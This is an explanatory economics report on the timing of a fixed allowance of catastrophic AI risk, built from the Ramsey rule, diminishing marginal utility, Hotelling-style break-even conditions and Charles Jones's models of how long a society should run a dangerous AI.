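# When to accept catastrophic AI risk: growing benefits against diminishing marginal utility

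## The question, and the concepts it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people much richer and healthier. Many researchers think it could also cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Economists have begun to study this as a trade-off, in which a society must accept some of the danger to get the benefits. Most of the debate is about how much danger is tolerable. Less attention has gone to the narrower question of when a society should accept the risk, once it has settled on a total amount.

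Suppose a government will tolerate a total catastrophe risk from AI of at most 1 percent. It can accept that risk this decade by letting companies build and release more capable systems now, or it can hold those systems back and accept the risk in twenty years. The risk is the same size either way, but the benefits and the people who receive them differ.

Waiting may increase the benefit gained by accepting a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. Twenty years of safety research could make each advance less dangerous, allowing more progress at the same risk, and a larger economy would have more uses for whatever AI provides. But people will probably be richer by then even without the extra AI, and money matters less to people who already have more of it. An additional $1,000 a year makes a big difference to a household living on $10,000 but is barely noticed by one living on $200,000. A larger benefit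 that arrives late can therefore add less to welfare than a smaller one that arrives early. Weighing these considerations requires a way to measure both risk and welfare.

### Risk allowances and hazard rates

The government's 1 percent is a *risk allowance*, a fixed total probability of catastrophe that a society is willing to accept over a period. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed something similar in *The Precipice*. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a passage in which Ord calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and describes it as a non-renewable resource. Ord's budget covers every source of danger for all time, while the government's allowance covers only AI over a stated period. If we divide the allowance into *units of risk* of a tenth of a percentage point each, the government has ten units, and the question of timing is when to use each one.

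Current policy proposals tend to limit the rate of risk rather than the total. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests several ways to slow AI development, including a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Three companies at that limit would use up the government's entire allowance in about ten days.

A limit of that kind applies to the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The condition is needed because such a catastrophe can happen only once, so the risk in year ten matters only if the world survived the first nine. The probability of catastrophe over a whole period depends on the hazard rate added up over that period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this total cumulative risk and picture it as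 the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. If that area is H, the probability of survival is e^(−H) and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, which gives a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent, compared with 12 percent by plain addition. The gap is much wider for large risks. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which can't be read as a probability because it is greater than 1.

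The correction hardly matters for small totals. If the government uses its ten units one after another, the exact probability of catastrophe is 0.9955 percent instead of 1 percent. No estimate of AI risk is nearly that precise, so adding the probabilities is accurate enough for an allowance of this size.

The length of the period matters more. A constant hazard, however low, eventually uses up any allowance. In Ord's example, a risk of 1 percent per century gives humanity another hundred centuries on average. If the risk falls by a tenth each century (1 percent, then 0.9, then 0.81), the chance of surviving every future century is a little over 90 percent. An allowance for an unlimited future makes sense only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero. An allowance for a few decades, like the government's, doesn't require this, but it leaves open what happens afterward.

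### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Economists measure a person's material standard of living by *consumption*, which in this literature means everything the person uses, often including things without a market price, such as clean air. *Utility* is the welfare that consumption produces, and *marginal utility* is the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. Marginal utility falls as people get richer. The *elasticity of marginal utility*, written η (eta), is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent.

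The standard utility function keeps η the same at every level of consumption. Its usual name is CRRA utility, for "constant relative risk aversion", and in the version that the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), it reads:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η) if η is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c if η = 1

Here c is consumption per person and ū is a constant explained below. (Jones writes γ for η, and the British Treasury writes μ.) Marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar of consumption, is the slope of this function, c^(−η). When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to 71 percent of its previous level if η is 0.5, to 50 percent if η is 1, to 35 percent if η is 1.5 and to 25 percent if η is 2.

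In the government's case, if consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, people will be 49 percent richer in twenty years. An extra dollar will then add 67 percent as much welfare as it does today if η is 1, and 45 percent as much if η is 2. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, people will be almost seven times richer, and an extra dollar will add 15 percent as much welfare as it does today if η is 1, and about 2 percent as much if η is 2. When growth is fast, a modest disagreement about η therefore leads to a large disagreement about how much welfare an extra dollar will add.

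Whether η is above 1 also determines whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose consumption keeps doubling. When η is 1, every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so utility grows slowly but without limit. When η is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before: a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, in suitable units. The sum never exceeds 1, however many doublings follow. For any η above 1, each doubling adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added, so the total gain is finite. Utility is then *bounded*, meaning that it approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift it above. In Jones's formula, this ceiling is the constant ū.

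How seriously to take the ceiling is open to dispute, because it depends on extending the utility curve well past the incomes for which there is evidence about η. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in her survey *Discounting for climate change* that economists assume a constant η merely because it makes the mathematics tractable. Nobody has observed how much a person values the last dollar at a hundred times today's average American income, and AI might create goods for which rich people would pay a great deal. This objection has little force for the twenty-year choice at ordinary growth rates, where the extension is short, but it has more in scenarios where AI makes consumption grow explosively.

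Greaves also points out that η in the standard framework measures how much people dislike three different things: risk, inequality between people alive at the same time, and inequality between earlier and later people. Someone can coherently care a lot about one of these and little about another. The government's choice of date depends on attitudes to the third, but many estimates of η come from insurance purchases or income taxes, which reveal attitudes to the first two.

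### The Ramsey rule

Richer people are one reason to count a future benefit for less. Impatience is another. The *pure discount rate*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future welfare itself gets less weight, whatever anyone's income. The two combine in the *Ramsey rule*:

r = ρ + ηg

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and r is the rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value over time. The reasoning is short. A unit of consumption that arrives in year t adds marginal utility, which shrinks by ηg a year because consumption is growing by g a year. The weight on that utility shrinks by a further ρ a year. The total rate of decline is the sum.

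The rule is named after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* in 1928. The formula does not appear in that paper, but it follows from the attitude to saving set out there, as SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek observe in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Ramsey thought ρ should be zero and called a preference for earlier welfare "ethically indefensible". Many philosophers agree, but many economists do not, partly because a zero rate can require the present generation to save most of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway.

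Governments use this rule to compare costs and benefits in different years. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, sets out its version in *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. It puts η at 1 and growth at 2 percent, and adds 1.5 percent for time preference, for a total of 3.5 percent. At that rate, a benefit worth £1 in twenty years is worth about 50p today. With an η of 2, the rate would be 5.5 percent and the same benefit would be worth about 34p. On the ministry's numbers, waiting twenty years to take a unit of risk is worthwhile only if that unit then brings roughly twice the benefit it would bring today. The *break-even growth rate* is the yearly growth in benefits at which taking the risk now and taking it later are equally good. In the basic case, it is ρ + ηg.

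The inputs can matter more than any other part of an analysis. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus both used the Ramsey rule but arrived at discount rates of 1.4 and 5 percent, respectively. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to that difference. Most of the difference came from the ηg term, which was 1.3 percent for Stern and 4 percent for Nordhaus.

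Two cautions apply when the subject is AI. The first concerns extinction. Of the British figure's 1.5 percent for time preference, 1 percentage point already stands for catastrophic risk, because a future benefit is worth less if nobody may be there to enjoy it. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that the discount rate should include only background risk, meaning risk that the decision at hand does not affect. The risk that a government accepts by permitting more powerful AI is a consequence of its decision, so it has to count as a cost. If an analyst put it into ρ instead, a more dangerous policy would make the future look less worth protecting.

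The other caution is that the Ramsey rule is meant for valuing marginal changes, such as a new railway line, which are too small to alter the path of the economy. A technology that multiplies everyone's income changes g, the growth rate used to calculate the discount rate, so the analyst has to compare total utility with and without the technology. The rule still works for a single small unit of risk, provided that g includes any growth AI brings by other routes.

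### The value of a year of life

So far the comparison has been between consumption now and consumption later. Catastrophe takes away life itself, and to set that loss against extra consumption one needs an exchange rate. The *value of a year of life*, v, supplies it:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) c)

The numerator is the utility of living for a year at consumption c. Dividing it by marginal utility, u′(c), converts it into an amount of consumption, and dividing that amount by c expresses it in years of consumption. If v is 6, a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

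That is about the figure Jones uses for the United States. It rests on the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, explains the method in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). If someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, multiplying that by a thousand gives $10 million. Jones spreads that sum over the forty years a typical 40-year-old might have left, then divides the resulting $250,000 a year by yearly consumption of about $40,000.

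Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When η is above 1, the term c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative, so without a positive constant ū, life would have lower utility than death. Jones chooses ū so that v is 6 for today's American. The constant doesn't change marginal utility, so it doesn't affect the Ramsey rule and matters only when lives are at stake.

Whether v rises with income depends mainly on η. Suppose v is 6 and consumption rises by 1 percent. The utility of a year of life then rises by one sixth of a percent. The divisor in v, u′(c)c, changes by (1 − η) percent, because consumption rises by 1 percent and marginal utility falls by η percent. If η is 1, the divisor doesn't change, so v rises slightly. If η is 2, the divisor falls by 1 percent and v rises by about 1.2 percent. If η is 0.5, the divisor grows faster than utility, so v falls. The table is calculated from Jones's utility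 function, with v set to 6 today in every row.

| η | Highest possible utility, as a multiple of today's | v after consumption doubles | v after consumption rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | no limit | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 9.3 | 23 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 13 | 69 |

In the bottom row, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than a year at today's American average. More consumption would therefore add little compared with the great deal a person would lose by dying, which is why v rises so steeply.

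When the risk allowance is fixed, v doesn't affect the total risk. It matters once a society can revise the total, because people whose lives have become worth more in consumption terms may no longer want to take as much risk as their parents allowed. It also matters when AI's benefits take the form of longer lives, since v is also used to convert those into consumption.

Several models combine these elements. Jones weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society can give up consumption for safety as technology advances. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology whose harms are still uncertain, and Nick Bostrom measures the benefits in years of life. Gan models the monthly risk ceilings that the AI Futures Project and others have proposed.

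## A fixed risk allowance in a growing economy: when waiting pays

The government has to choose when to use each of its ten units of risk. If it uses one today, companies release a system they would otherwise have held back, and people receive a benefit worth B in consumption. If it keeps the unit, the same risk will probably bring a larger benefit later, but to richer people.

The economist Harold Hotelling solved a problem of this kind in 1931 for mines and oil wells. An owner can sell a barrel of oil now and bank the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Leaving it pays only if the price, minus the cost of extraction, grows faster than money in the bank. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) finds the same rule in problems as different as when to retire and when an animal should stop growing and start to breed. In each case it is best to wait while the reward grows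 faster than the discount rate and to act when the two rates are equal.

The application to an allowance of AI risk is new to this report. Gan models a similar subject, AI pacing, but reports catastrophe risk and the value of AI services separately. The model does not convert one into the other, so it has no break-even rate.

### The break-even condition

The welfare gained from a unit of risk used in year t is the product of three terms. The benefit, measured in consumption, has grown to B e^(bt). Each unit of consumption adds c^(−η) e^(−ηgt) to welfare, where c is today's consumption per person. The weight on welfare in that year is e^(−ρt). Multiplied together, they give the present value of the unit:

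V(t) = B c^(−η) e^((b − ρ − ηg)t)

The rates compound continuously, so they simply add up in the exponent. B and c^(−η) are the same whatever date the government picks, so the date matters only through the exponent, and the present value grows at b − ρ − ηg a year. Waiting therefore pays if

b > ρ + ηg

The right-hand side is the discount rate from the Ramsey rule, which here becomes the break-even growth rate. With a pure discount rate of 1 percent, it takes these values:

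| η | Break-even growth rate if consumption grows 2% a year | Break-even growth rate if consumption grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

Each extra percentage point of consumption growth raises the threshold by η points, so people who disagree about η get thresholds that are further apart when growth is faster. The gap is at most three percentage points at ordinary growth rates and up to fifteen at 10 percent growth.

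Suppose the benefit per unit of risk grows by 10 percent a year and η is 1.5. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the threshold is 4 percent, so the value of an unused unit rises by 6 percent a year. A unit kept for ten years is then worth 1.82 times as much as one used today. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 16 percent, so the value falls by 6 percent a year and the kept unit is worth only 0.55 times as much. In both cases, the benefit after ten years is 2.7 times today's in consumption terms, and the values differ only because the people receiving it are richer in the second case.

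The benefit per unit of risk is the benefit of an advance divided by the risk of making it, so its growth rate, b, is the growth rate of the benefit plus the rate at which the risk falls. If safety research halves the risk of a given advance every ten years, that alone adds about 7 percentage points to b. In the table, a b of 7 percent is enough to justify waiting at every η when consumption grows by 2 percent, but only at an η of 0.5 when consumption grows by 10 percent. Progress in safety research therefore justifies delay only if it is fast relative to the growth of the economy.

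Because only the difference between the two sides matters, people can reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether rewards are growing slowly or being heavily discounted. A government that uses its allowance early may be impatient, expect safety research to stall, or expect everyone to be rich soon. Arguing with it about the ethics of impatience will achieve little if its real reason is one of the other two.

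The calculation also assumes that an unused unit of the allowance remains available for later. This holds for *transition risk*, which comes from advancing to a new level of technology. But some of the danger may be *state risk*, which builds up with time spent at a level. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, as Gan notes, but state risk continues. If the AI systems already in use bring a state risk of 0.02 percentage points a year, they use up four of the government's ten units in twenty years.

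This is a reason to move early only if moving early reduces the state risk, perhaps because newer systems help control older ones. If more capable systems are more dangerous to have around, moving early adds years of exposure to them, and waiting becomes more attractive than the basic condition implies. The rest of this section ignores state risk.

### When a unit of risk buys a percentage of consumption

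So far b and g have been separate numbers, but in practice they may be linked, since many benefits scale with the size of the economy. An AI system that makes every worker 1 percent more productive adds more dollars to a rich economy than to a poor one.

Suppose a unit of risk buys a single year's gain equal to a fixed percentage of consumption in the year the government uses it. The benefit then grows exactly as fast as consumption, so b = g. Substituting this into the break-even condition gives g > ρ + ηg, or

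(1 − η)g > ρ

If η is 1 or more, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the condition fails whenever ρ is positive, however fast the economy grows. When η is above 1, faster growth makes waiting worse.

A gain of x percent in consumption c adds x percent of c × c^(−η), or c^(1−η), to welfare. As people get richer, 1 percent of their consumption becomes a larger amount, but each dollar of it matters less. When η is 1, these two changes cancel exactly, so a 1 percent raise is worth as much to a millionaire as to a labourer. Waiting then gains nothing, and even slight impatience favours acting now. When η is above 1, marginal utility falls fast enough that the same percentage gain is worth less later, which also favours acting now. When η is below 1, the gain is worth more later, and waiting pays if growth is fast enough to outweigh impatience, ρ, as well.

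If ρ is 1 percent and consumption grows by 10 percent a year, a unit of the risk allowance kept for twenty years is worth 2.2 times as much as a unit used today when η is 0.5, 0.82 times as much when η is 1, and 0.11 times as much when η is 2. If growth is 2 percent, η is 0.5 and ρ is unchanged, the two sides of the condition are equal and the date makes no difference.

The same threshold, η = 1, appears in climate economics. *The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) assumes that damage from warming is proportional to world output. Growth makes future people richer, which is a reason to do less for them, but it also increases the damage they face. The discount rate for this damage is ρ + (η − 1)g, so growth reduces the optimal carbon price only if η is above 1.

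#### Gains that last

Most of AI's benefits would last more than a year. A new drug or a better way of designing chips stays useful, so a government that delays it loses the benefit in every year of the delay. The same condition mostly still applies to these lasting benefits.

Let a unit used in year t raise consumption by a certain percentage in that year and every later year. Let the percentage that a unit can buy grow by a per year as safety research advances, starting from x today. In any year s after the gain arrives, its contribution to welfare is proportional to e^(−(ρ + (η−1)g)s). Adding up the contributions from year t onward gives a present value of

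x c^(1−η) e^((a − ρ − (η−1)g)t) / (ρ + (η−1)g)

The divisor doesn't depend on the date, so waiting pays if a > ρ + (η − 1)g. For a gain that lasts a single year, the benefit in consumption units grows at rate b = a + g, and substituting this into the original condition gives the same inequality. Making the gain permanent multiplies the value of every unit by the same factor, so the best date doesn't change.

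With an η of 1.5 and consumption growing by 2 percent a year, the percentage gain from a unit of risk has to rise by more than 2 percent a year to justify a delay. A unit that yields a permanent 1 percent gain today would have to yield more than 1.22 percent in ten years. If consumption grew by 10 percent a year, it would have to yield more than 1.82 percent.

The formula needs a positive divisor, so it does not apply when η is below 1 and (1 − η)g exceeds ρ. The contributions then grow over time and their sum is infinite. These are exactly the conditions under which waiting is better for a single year's gain. But if the gain is permanent and its percentage never changes, a unit used now brings the same gain after the later date as a unit used then, and also brings it in the years before. Delay can therefore be better only if the percentage on offer is rising, whatever the value of η.

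Extra years of life are different because the welfare from each one, u(c), rises as people get richer. Discounting for wealth therefore drops out of the condition. For waiting to pay, the number of life-years saved per unit of risk has to grow only by ρ minus the growth rate of u(c). In Jones's calibration, 2 percent consumption growth raises u(c) by about a third of a percent a year at first, so the threshold is about 0.7 percent. If AI's main benefit is medical, diminishing marginal utility therefore gives little reason for front-loading (accepting most of the allowance early), and the case for early medical progress has to rest on the people who would die while waiting for it.

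### One date or several

The condition gives the best date for using one unit, but the government has ten. Whether it should use them all together depends on how the benefit changes as it uses more of them at once.

If the tenth unit used in a year yields as much benefit as the first, the best date for one unit is the best date for all of them, so there is no reason to split them. In the example with b at 10 percent and η at 1.5, a government choosing between now and ten years from now would save all ten units if consumption grows by 2 percent and use all ten today if it grows by 10 percent. A small change in g near the threshold would move the whole allowance from one date to the other, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that every unit yields the same benefit.

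A government would normally start with the advances that bring the most benefit for the least risk before moving on to worse ones. Suppose that, at either date, the second unit of risk brings half as much benefit as the first, the third brings a third as much, and so on. The best plan is to rank all the possible uses by present value and choose the top ten. With 2 percent consumption growth, that means using three units now and seven later, while with 10 percent growth it means seven now and three later. The same factors now shift the split between the dates instead of putting the whole allowance at one date.

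Tannira and Bettencourt make this distinction in general terms. With constant returns, there is a single best date to use the resource. With diminishing returns, the decision-maker spreads it over time until the last unit used has the same discounted value at every date. For a risk allowance, this means that the benefit from the last unit of risk used each year should grow at exactly ρ + ηg. If it grows faster, the schedule uses too much risk too early, and if it grows more slowly, the schedule saves too much for later.

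A regulator has been too permissive if the least valuable AI system it permits this year brings much less benefit per unit of risk than the best one it expects to refuse in ten years' time, even after discounting the later benefit at ρ + ηg. This test doesn't require agreement on the right size of the allowance, but it does require estimates of both systems' risks, which are hard to come by.

Diminishing marginal utility also creates diminishing returns. If the government uses all ten units at once and the benefits are large, the last unit's benefit goes to people whom the other nine have already made richer. So it makes sense to spread the units out somewhat over time, even if using ten units together adds exactly ten times as much consumption as using one. The effect is negligible when each unit adds a fraction of a percent to consumption, but considerable when it adds 20 or 30 percent.

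### Why the waiting has to end

If b stays above ρ + ηg for ever, the rule seems to imply that we should never use the allowance, because a unit is always worth more a year later. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that when both rates are constant, someone who starts waiting never stops. Beard and Kaczmarek describe the same problem for savings, where a person who always reinvests grows rich but lives in poverty. Although each delay looks like an improvement, waiting for ever is the worst plan available, because an allowance that nobody uses brings no benefit.

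The problem goes away because b can't stay high forever. Part of b comes from falling risk per advance. If that risk kept halving, ten units of risk would soon cover every advance society could use, and another unit would add no benefit. If instead some danger remains that no research can remove, the risk per advance stops falling at that floor, and safety research no longer adds to b. The rest of b comes from finding more valuable uses of AI, and fewer of those will remain to be found.

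If b falls over time, the best date to use the unit is when b reaches ρ + ηg. Suppose the benefit per unit rises each year by a tenth of today's level, so that it doubles in ten years and triples in twenty. Its growth rate, b, then falls from 10 percent today to 5 percent after ten years and about 3.3 percent after twenty. With consumption growing by 2 percent a year, the best date is 40 years away if η is 0.5, about 23 years if η is 1, 15 years if η is 1.5 and 10 years if η is 2. With consumption growing by 10 percent a year, it is about 7 years away if η is 0.5. For the other three values of η, ρ + ηg is above 10 percent from the start, so the government should use the unit at once.

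These dates vary a lot, but missing the best date by a moderate amount loses little value. Near that date, the value of a unit hardly changes from year to year because the benefit's growth rate almost equals the discount rate. With η at 1.5 and 2 percent growth, a government that acts five years early loses about 2 percent of the unit's value. Acting immediately, which is fifteen years early, loses about 27 percent.

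Even if b never slowed, diminishing marginal utility would eventually end the waiting for anyone with an η of 1 or more and a positive ρ. The basic condition treats the benefit as small compared with consumption, but it doesn't stay small. If b is 10 percent and g is 2 percent, a benefit that starts at 1 percent of a year's consumption equals a full year's consumption after 58 years. By then, the first part of the benefit adds much more to welfare than the last part. For an η of 1.5, the present value of the unit peaks after about 81 years, when the benefit is about six and a half times a year's consumption. It then falls because people are close to the utility ceiling. With an η of 0.5 there is no ceiling, and on the same numbers the value keeps rising forever, so someone with an η that low would never stop waiting unless b slowed.

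The calculation shows that the ceiling has little restraining effect at ordinary growth rates. A date 81 years away is too distant to plan around, and decisions over the next few decades depend on how soon b slows.

### The years before a catastrophe

Waiting also reduces the loss from a catastrophe. A catastrophe would destroy everything after it, so if it came in twenty years rather than today, people would at least have had those twenty years. This is an extra reason to wait that the basic condition leaves out.

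The size of this effect depends on how much a unit of risk costs compared with what it buys. Let δ be the probability of catastrophe in one unit (0.001 in the example), M the welfare benefit of the unit at the date of use, and W the welfare that the world would enjoy from that date onward if it survived, discounted to that date. The expected cost of the unit is δW. Delaying it by a year spares the world a chance δ of losing that year's welfare, u. Including this gain changes the condition for waiting to

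b > ρ + ηg − δu/M

The last term, δu/M, is at most ρ if the risk is worth accepting and yearly utility does not fall over time. The first condition means that the benefit M is at least as large as the expected loss δW. The second means that W is at least u/ρ, the value of enjoying today's utility for ever, so M is at least δu/ρ. The gain from a later catastrophe can therefore at most cancel the pure discount rate, and the break-even growth rate lies between ηg and ρ + ηg.

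With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the threshold is between 3 and 4 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent, and between 15 and 16 percent if it grows by 10 percent. In the second case the correction is too small to matter. Most of the threshold comes from consumption growth, and that part doesn't depend on when the catastrophe happens.

Where the threshold lies within its range depends on how large the risk's benefit is relative to its expected loss. Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which is Jones's value, and yearly utility stays constant. At a ρ of 1 percent, the whole future is then worth 600 years of consumption, and a unit of risk carries an expected loss of 0.6 years of consumption. If the unit's benefit is also 0.6 years, accepting it is barely worthwhile and the threshold falls by the full percentage point. If the benefit is 3 years, the threshold falls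 by only 0.2 points. The threshold falls most for risks that are barely worth taking, because their expected loss is almost as large as their benefit, and postponing a loss is as useful as getting an equal benefit sooner.

Koopmans's *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* examines a starker version of the link between impatience and the end of the world. In its model, people need a minimum amount of an exhaustible resource each year to survive, and all life ends when the resource runs out. They can live well for a shorter time or frugally for a longer one, and discounting the future leads them to choose the earlier end. With a risk allowance, the probability of catastrophe is the same whatever date the government picks, so waiting gains only the extra time before the risk is taken.

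The limit does not hold if welfare will fall. A society that expects to decline for other reasons has less to lose later than it has now, so avoiding risk in the near years matters more. The same applies if the government cares only about people alive today, who will die within a century. W is then smaller than u/ρ, and the threshold can drop below ηg.

### When AI's benefits and people's wealth rise together

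Nobody knows b or g in advance, and the two are probably positively correlated. If AI turns out to be extremely useful, each unit of risk will bring large benefits, but people will also be much richer because of the AI they already have. If AI turns out to be less useful, the benefits per unit of risk and the growth in wealth will both be modest. Waiting therefore brings the largest benefits in the futures where people need them least.

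Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, the benefit of a unit of risk and consumption per person are both 1, as they are today. In the other, both are 10. A unit used today is worth 1. Ignoring ρ, we find the value of a unit used later by multiplying the benefit by marginal utility within each future and then averaging the two results. Averaging the benefits alone gives 5.5, which makes waiting look attractive but leaves out marginal utility.

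If η is 1, marginal utility in the rich future is a tenth of today's, so the benefit of 10 is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. The benefit in the poor future is also worth 1, so the average is 1 and the government gains nothing by waiting. If η is 2, marginal utility in the rich future is a hundredth of today's, so the benefit there is worth 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The benefit in the poor future is still worth 1, so the average is 0.55 and the government loses almost half the value of the unit by waiting. Nearly all of the remaining value comes from the poor future, in which AI achieved little.

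The table compares this with two other ways of treating the same numbers.

| Treatment of the later date | Value of a unit if η = 1 | Value of a unit if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and consumption both certain to be 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Each is 1 or 10, independently of the other | 3.03 | 2.78 |
| Both are 1, or both are 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Unit used today, for comparison | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If benefits and wealth were independent, waiting would roughly triple the value of a unit. Their correlation removes the whole gain if η is 1 and turns it into a loss if η is 2. The calculation in the first row uses average consumption as though it were certain. This undervalues waiting when η is 2, because it ignores the chance that people will still be poor enough to need the benefit badly. Uncertainty about growth by itself favours waiting, but the correlation makes waiting less valuable.

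How strongly benefits correlate with wealth depends on why units of risk become more valuable. If b is high because AI has become more capable, the link to wealth is direct. If b is high because safety researchers have found a better way to test models, the link is weaker, at least until companies use it to build more AI. Benefits could even be largest when people are poorest, for instance if AI were the remedy for a long depression. In the example, swapping the benefits between the two futures would make a later unit worth about 5 at either value of η, and waiting would be clearly right.

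Climate economists have studied the same problem for carbon budgets, which limit total emissions instead of total risk. Van der Ploeg starts from a risk tolerance, much as an AI regulator might. If the world accepts a 10 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C of warming, it can emit 994 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2015 onward. At a tolerance of 1 percent, it can emit 766 billion. Setting aside the ordinary damage from warming, the carbon price that keeps emissions within the budget rises at ρ + ηg, or 4.4 percent a year with his values of 1.5 percent for ρ, 1.45 for η and 2 percent for g. Gollier (2024), in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, adds uncertainty about growth and weights the cost of cutting emissions in each future by marginal utility in that future, as in the example above. If cuts cost more in futures where people consume more, society should postpone some of them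 and use more of the budget early. In his calibration for the European Union, this correlation makes the expected carbon price rise by about 3.5 percent a year, although the interest rate is only about 1 percent. Uncertainty about green technology has the opposite effect, because a breakthrough makes people richer and also makes a tonne of the carbon budget less valuable. A breakthrough in AI safety would make a unit of the risk allowance more valuable, at least until the allowance was large enough for everything society wanted to build. Uncertainty about safety technology would therefore strengthen the case for using some of the allowance early.

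## Jones's models: a society that accepts less risk as it grows rich

So far the government has had a fixed allowance of risk and has chosen only when to use it. But the wealth that makes late benefits less valuable may also change how much risk people are willing to take. Jones's models allow for this by not fixing the total risk in advance. Society keeps taking risks until the benefit no longer exceeds the expected loss of life.

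### Research as Russian roulette

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in a journal in 2016) compares economic growth to a game of Russian roulette. Most new ideas make people richer, but occasionally one kills many people. In the model, each generation is a single person who lives for one period and decides only whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction ḡ, a gain that later generations inherit. With probability π, it kills the generation that tried it. Without research, consumption stays the same and nobody is in danger.

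Since death has a utility of zero, research is worth doing if

(1 − π) u(c(1 + ḡ)) > u(c)

When ḡ is small, the utility of the higher consumption is approximately u(c) + u′(c)ḡc. Substituting this and moving the terms in u(c) to the right gives

(1 − π) u′(c)ḡc > π u(c)

The left-hand side is the expected gain from higher consumption, and the right-hand side is the expected loss of life. Dividing both sides by (1 − π)u′(c)c leaves

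ḡ > π/(1 − π) × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. Growth and risk are the same for every generation, so the decision changes over time only if v does.

When η is below 1, Jones sets the constant ū to zero, which makes v equal to 1/(1 − η) at every income. Every generation then faces the same choice, so research continues forever if growth is large enough relative to the risk, and otherwise never starts. With an η of 0.5, v is 2, so growth has to be at least about twice the probability of disaster for research to go ahead.

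When η is above 1, v rises without limit as people get richer. However small the risk, some generation will eventually be rich enough to refuse it, and growth will then stop. The same happens when η is exactly 1, although v rises only with the logarithm of consumption.

How long research continues before it stops depends heavily on η. Suppose each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent, carries a 0.1 percent chance of disaster and starts from a v of 6. Under Jones's exact condition, research stops after about 55 rounds if η is 2, when people are three times as rich as at the start. If η is 1.5, it stops after about 100 rounds, when they are seven times as rich. If η is 1, which means utility is logarithmic, it continues for about 700 rounds, until people are roughly a million times as rich, and by then the chance that a disaster has killed at least one generation is about 50 percent.

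The roulette model leaves out research that makes life safer. In a fuller model, Jones divides scientists and workers between ordinary consumption goods and life-saving ones, such as airbags and new surgical techniques. As people get richer, it becomes best to move more scientists and workers to life-saving goods. Consumption then keeps growing, but more slowly than it could, perhaps by 1 percent a year instead of 4.

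### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to AI. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper; the journal version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as society uses it, with a hazard rate of δ a year. (In the previous section, δ was the size of one unit of risk.) Society chooses T, the number of years it uses the AI. Over that time, consumption rises to c₀e^(gT), and the probability of survival falls to e^(−δT).

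To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for ever, without further growth. With N people and a pure discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. A further year of AI adds g × u′(c)c to utility and puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should therefore continue while g × u′(c)c is greater than δ × u(c), and stop at the consumption level c* where

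v(c*) = g/δ

If AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption at a hazard of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10. Society should then run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six to ten years of consumption. The table shows how long that takes. Jones did not tabulate an η of 1.5, so that row applies the rule to a new value.

| η | Consumption at the stop, as a multiple of today's | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
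|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow about 55-fold before v reaches 10. That is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today, and Jones's planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for that much growth. With an η of 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent.

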